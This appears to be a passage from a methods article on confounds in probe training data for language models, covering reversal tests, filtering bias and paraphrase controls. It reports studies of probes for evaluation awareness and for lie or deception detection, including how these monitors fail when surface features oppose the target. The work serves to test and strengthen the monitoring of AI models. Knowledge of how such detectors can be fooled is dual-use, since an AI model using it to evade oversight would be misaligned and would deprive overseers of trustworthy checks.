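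The paper describes three further controls but doesn't run them: holding out particular words, testing on paraphrases, and building pairs in which a surface feature such as length no longer correlates with the moral label. It argues that holding out a kind of pair covers the first and third, but this is doubtful for the third. If the moral version were slightly longer in all four kinds of pair, a probe that detected length would also pass the test.

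### Reversing the confound

A more direct test uses texts in which the suspected feature would predict the wrong label for the target. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied this test to probes for evaluation awareness. The usual training data contrasts benchmark questions, many of them multiple-choice, with casual user requests. Devbunova matched the two groups in length and added the missing combinations: user requests that a model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and conversational prompts from a dialogue benchmark. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

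| Prompts | Probe trained on the ordinary contrast | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in conversational form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests in conversational form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe detected the format, even though length was matched. The second did much better, but it could have learned to recognize the sources instead of the target property. Both groups of user requests came from one collection of conversations, and all the conversational tests came from one benchmark. A conversational test from a new source would help show whether the probe had learned the sources.

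An editing error at first hid the size of the problem, which shows that one off-target change can mask another. The model that rewrote the user requests sometimes filled in an answer, and the first probe then classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, that probe classified 94% to 95% of the rewrites as evaluation.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, applied the same idea to eight existing probes for truth or deception. Each of their three test sets reverses the usual link between truth and another feature. In one, the model must calculate 7 + 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the wrong answer as "[11]", which follows it. A probe for compliance will get these backwards. The other sets make the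 false answer likelier than the true one, or make it agree with the beliefs of a character whom the model is playing. Every existing probe failed on at least one set.

Their main dataset shows how to remove a confound in the prompt. It contains 8,916 responses from models acting as either a helpful assistant or a character such as a flat-earther. Initially, the instruction to play the character predicted every false answer. The researchers then placed both the true and the false answer after the same instruction, and many probes failed. Their own probe passed all three reversal tests, but its training data included correct answers that conflict with instructions, which gave it an advantage on the compliance test. Its success is weaker evidence that it would withstand confounds nobody has thought of.

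Adding examples where the confound is absent or reversed also works during training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes earlier findings that a probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes truth with grammatical polarity, and that adding negated statements separates the two.

A distracting feature can mislead a probe trained without labels, even when the feature is independent of the label. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of mathematics problems and modified one of the two at random. When they added a character who agreed with the chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2. On political statements,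 nearly all the methods predicted the speaker's leaning better than factual accuracy, even when the prompt was about accuracy.

These methods either used no labels or learned from labels on an easier task, so the results don't measure what happens to a probe trained on confounded pairs. But the results suggest which confounds to remove first. The size of a textual change is a poor guide to this, because a remark that somebody agrees can interfere with a probe more than a change of tense throughout the solution.

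### How filtering creates a confound

Suppose a researcher starts with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews and has each one rewritten with the opposite sentiment. The editor also slightly polishes every text it rewrites. Half the texts of each sentiment are edits, so polish doesn't predict sentiment. A judge then rejects 10% of the edits meant to be negative and 50% of those meant to be positive.

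| | Edits to negative | Edits to positive |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs before filtering | 500 | 500 |
| Rejected | 50 | 250 |
| Pairs after filtering | 450 | 250 |

The positive texts now consist of 450 originals and 250 edits, and the negative texts of 250 originals and 450 edits. Somebody who always guessed that the polished version was negative would be right for 450 of 700 pairs, or 64%. If polishing raises one coordinate by 1.4, the average difference between positive and negative versions in that coordinate is

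1.4 × (250 − 450)/700 = −0.4.

The probe's direction becomes (1, −0.4), which is as wrong as the one in the length example, even though the editor treated edits to positive and edits to negative alike and every rejection may have been justified. Randomly dropping 200 of the edits to negative restores the balance. Giving the 250 edits to positive more weight in the average also restores it, without discarding data.

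Equal rejection rates don't guarantee that off-target features stay balanced either. Suppose that half the edits in each direction contain exclamation marks. Among edits to positive, the judge accepts 90% of those with exclamation marks and 50% of those without. Among edits to negative, it accepts 70% of both. The researcher keeps 70% of the edits in each direction, but 64% of the remaining positive edits have exclamation marks, compared with 50% of the negative ones. The researcher therefore has to compare off-target features in the filtered pairs.

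In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) measured another effect of filtering. They had language models check pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences in English and Quebec French, using pairs with many human judgments. Among the pairs that most people judged as intended, ten open models scored 18.9 points lower on those flagged by the main filter, Gemini 3.8 Flash, than on those it accepted. Removing every pair it flagged raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference. The pattern also appeared in Dutch, with a gap of 13.4 points.

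In one French pair, the intended sentence uses "copinages" and the other uses the English loanword "plugs". People chose the intended sentence 92% of the time, but the tested models preferred it only 20% of the time, and six of seven automatic validators flagged the pair. The filter removed 426 French pairs in total, only 85 of which had labels that people didn't support. It missed another 27 pairs with unsupported labels.

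Human filtering also selects easier pairs, since the pairs one person flagged were 13.7 points harder for the models. The gap was larger for all seven validators in the main comparison. Tang and Qu tested sentence probabilities rather than probes, but a probe reads the activations of a similar model. A test set filtered by a language model may therefore make the probe look more accurate than it is, which is another reason to have people label some of the rejected pairs.

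Filtering only one side of the pairs can introduce another difference between them. In the first moral dataset, a model helped check that the neutral sentences were morally neutral, because an earlier version with moral content in some of them had given unstable results. But if the filter also favored common verbs such as "greeted", the moral sentences would contain rarer words on average. Comparing word frequency between the two sides after filtering would show whether that happened.

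### An order of checks for a new dataset

It makes sense to start with the checks that don't need a probe, because they can still change which pairs the probe is trained on.

| Step | What to do | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep all versions of a source text on the same side of the split, and hold out whole templates or topics | Memorized texts and wording |
| 2 | Check labels by hand and compare rejection rates for the two directions of editing | Wrong labels and uneven filtering |
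| 3 | Compare length, tone and other features within the surviving pairs | Measurable off-target shifts |
| 4 | Train the probe and score paraphrase pairs with it | Responses to editing itself |
| 5 | Score pairs from another editor | Habits of the first editor |
| 6 | Test on texts in which a suspected confound opposes the target | Reliance on that confound |
| 7 | Classify natural texts one at a time, with the threshold fixed in advance | Faults that matter in use, including unsuspected ones |

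Putting one version of a text in the training set and the other in the test set can make results misleadingly low as well as misleadingly high. A word-based classifier may systematically mislabel the test version because it was trained on nearly the same words with the opposite label. Reblitz-Richardson avoided this by keeping both versions in the same fold.

**Paraphrase pairs.** The same editor rewrites texts without changing the target property, and the researcher subtracts the activations of each original from those of its paraphrase. In the length example, suppose all the targeted edits add the property and the editor lengthens whatever it rewrites. The paraphrases shift the activations by (0, 0.4) and raise the probe's score by 0.16, compared with 1.16 for the targeted edits. Subtracting the average paraphrase shift from the average targeted edit shift gives (1, 0), the clean direction.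 This works only if paraphrasing causes the same off-target changes as the targeted edit.

An average near zero isn't sufficient, because large changes in opposite directions cancel. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), which deals with training on preferences, offers a useful measure. It takes pairs with identical core features, so that every remaining difference *d*ₙ is spurious, and calculates

*C* = (1/*N*) Σ *d*ₙ*d*ₙᵀ.

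For a probe with direction *w*, the number *w*ᵀ*Cw* is the average squared change in its score across these pairs. If half the paraphrases raise the length coordinate by 1 and half lower it by 1, the average change is zero, but the score typically changes by 0.4, which is 40% of the change from the target alone.

Checking only whether the probe correctly orders pairs from a second editor is too weak a test. If the second editor shortens texts by 0.4 when it adds the target property, the score still rises by 1 − 0.16 = 0.84, so the probe orders every pair correctly. The order would reverse only if the editor shortened texts by more than 2.5. Comparing the increase of 0.84 with the original 1.16 is more informative, provided that both editors change the target by the same amount.

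Synthetic edits may not resemble the text a probe will be used on. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on 50,000 ordinary sentences and versions damaged by simple operations such as deleting or shuffling words. A language model judged 93.72% of a sample of the damaged sentences to be ungrammatical. Since natural mistakes rarely look like random deletions, the paper treats performance on real grammar benchmarks as the important test.

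With 200 labeled natural texts, the margin of error for an accuracy of 73% is about 6 points, which is small enough to reveal the fault in the length example. But natural data has confounds too. If positive texts also tend to be longer in the natural data, a probe that relies on length will do well, so this test can't replace the reversed examples in step 6.

**Double rewrites.** If step 4 shows that the probe responds to editing itself, double rewrites may provide better training pairs. No published probe study seems to have used them this way, so what follows is an inference from the work by Reber and colleagues on reward scores. Let *h* be the activations for a positive original, *h*′ those for its negative rewrite and *h*″ those for the text made positive again. If the first edit adds a polish vector *p* and the second adds no more, then

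*h* − *h*′ = *t* − *p*, but *h*″ − *h*′ = *t*.

The researcher would average *h*″ − *h*′ over the dataset and use the result as the direction. As with reward scores, this assumes that polish has the same effect whatever the sentiment, which may not hold in a neural network. The average would also still include changes that depend on which way the text was edited.

Comparing the directions from single and double rewrites is a useful check. If they are nearly the same, the editor's general polish had little effect on the single-rewrite probe. If they differ, either that probe learned some of that polish or the second rewrites failed to restore the target.
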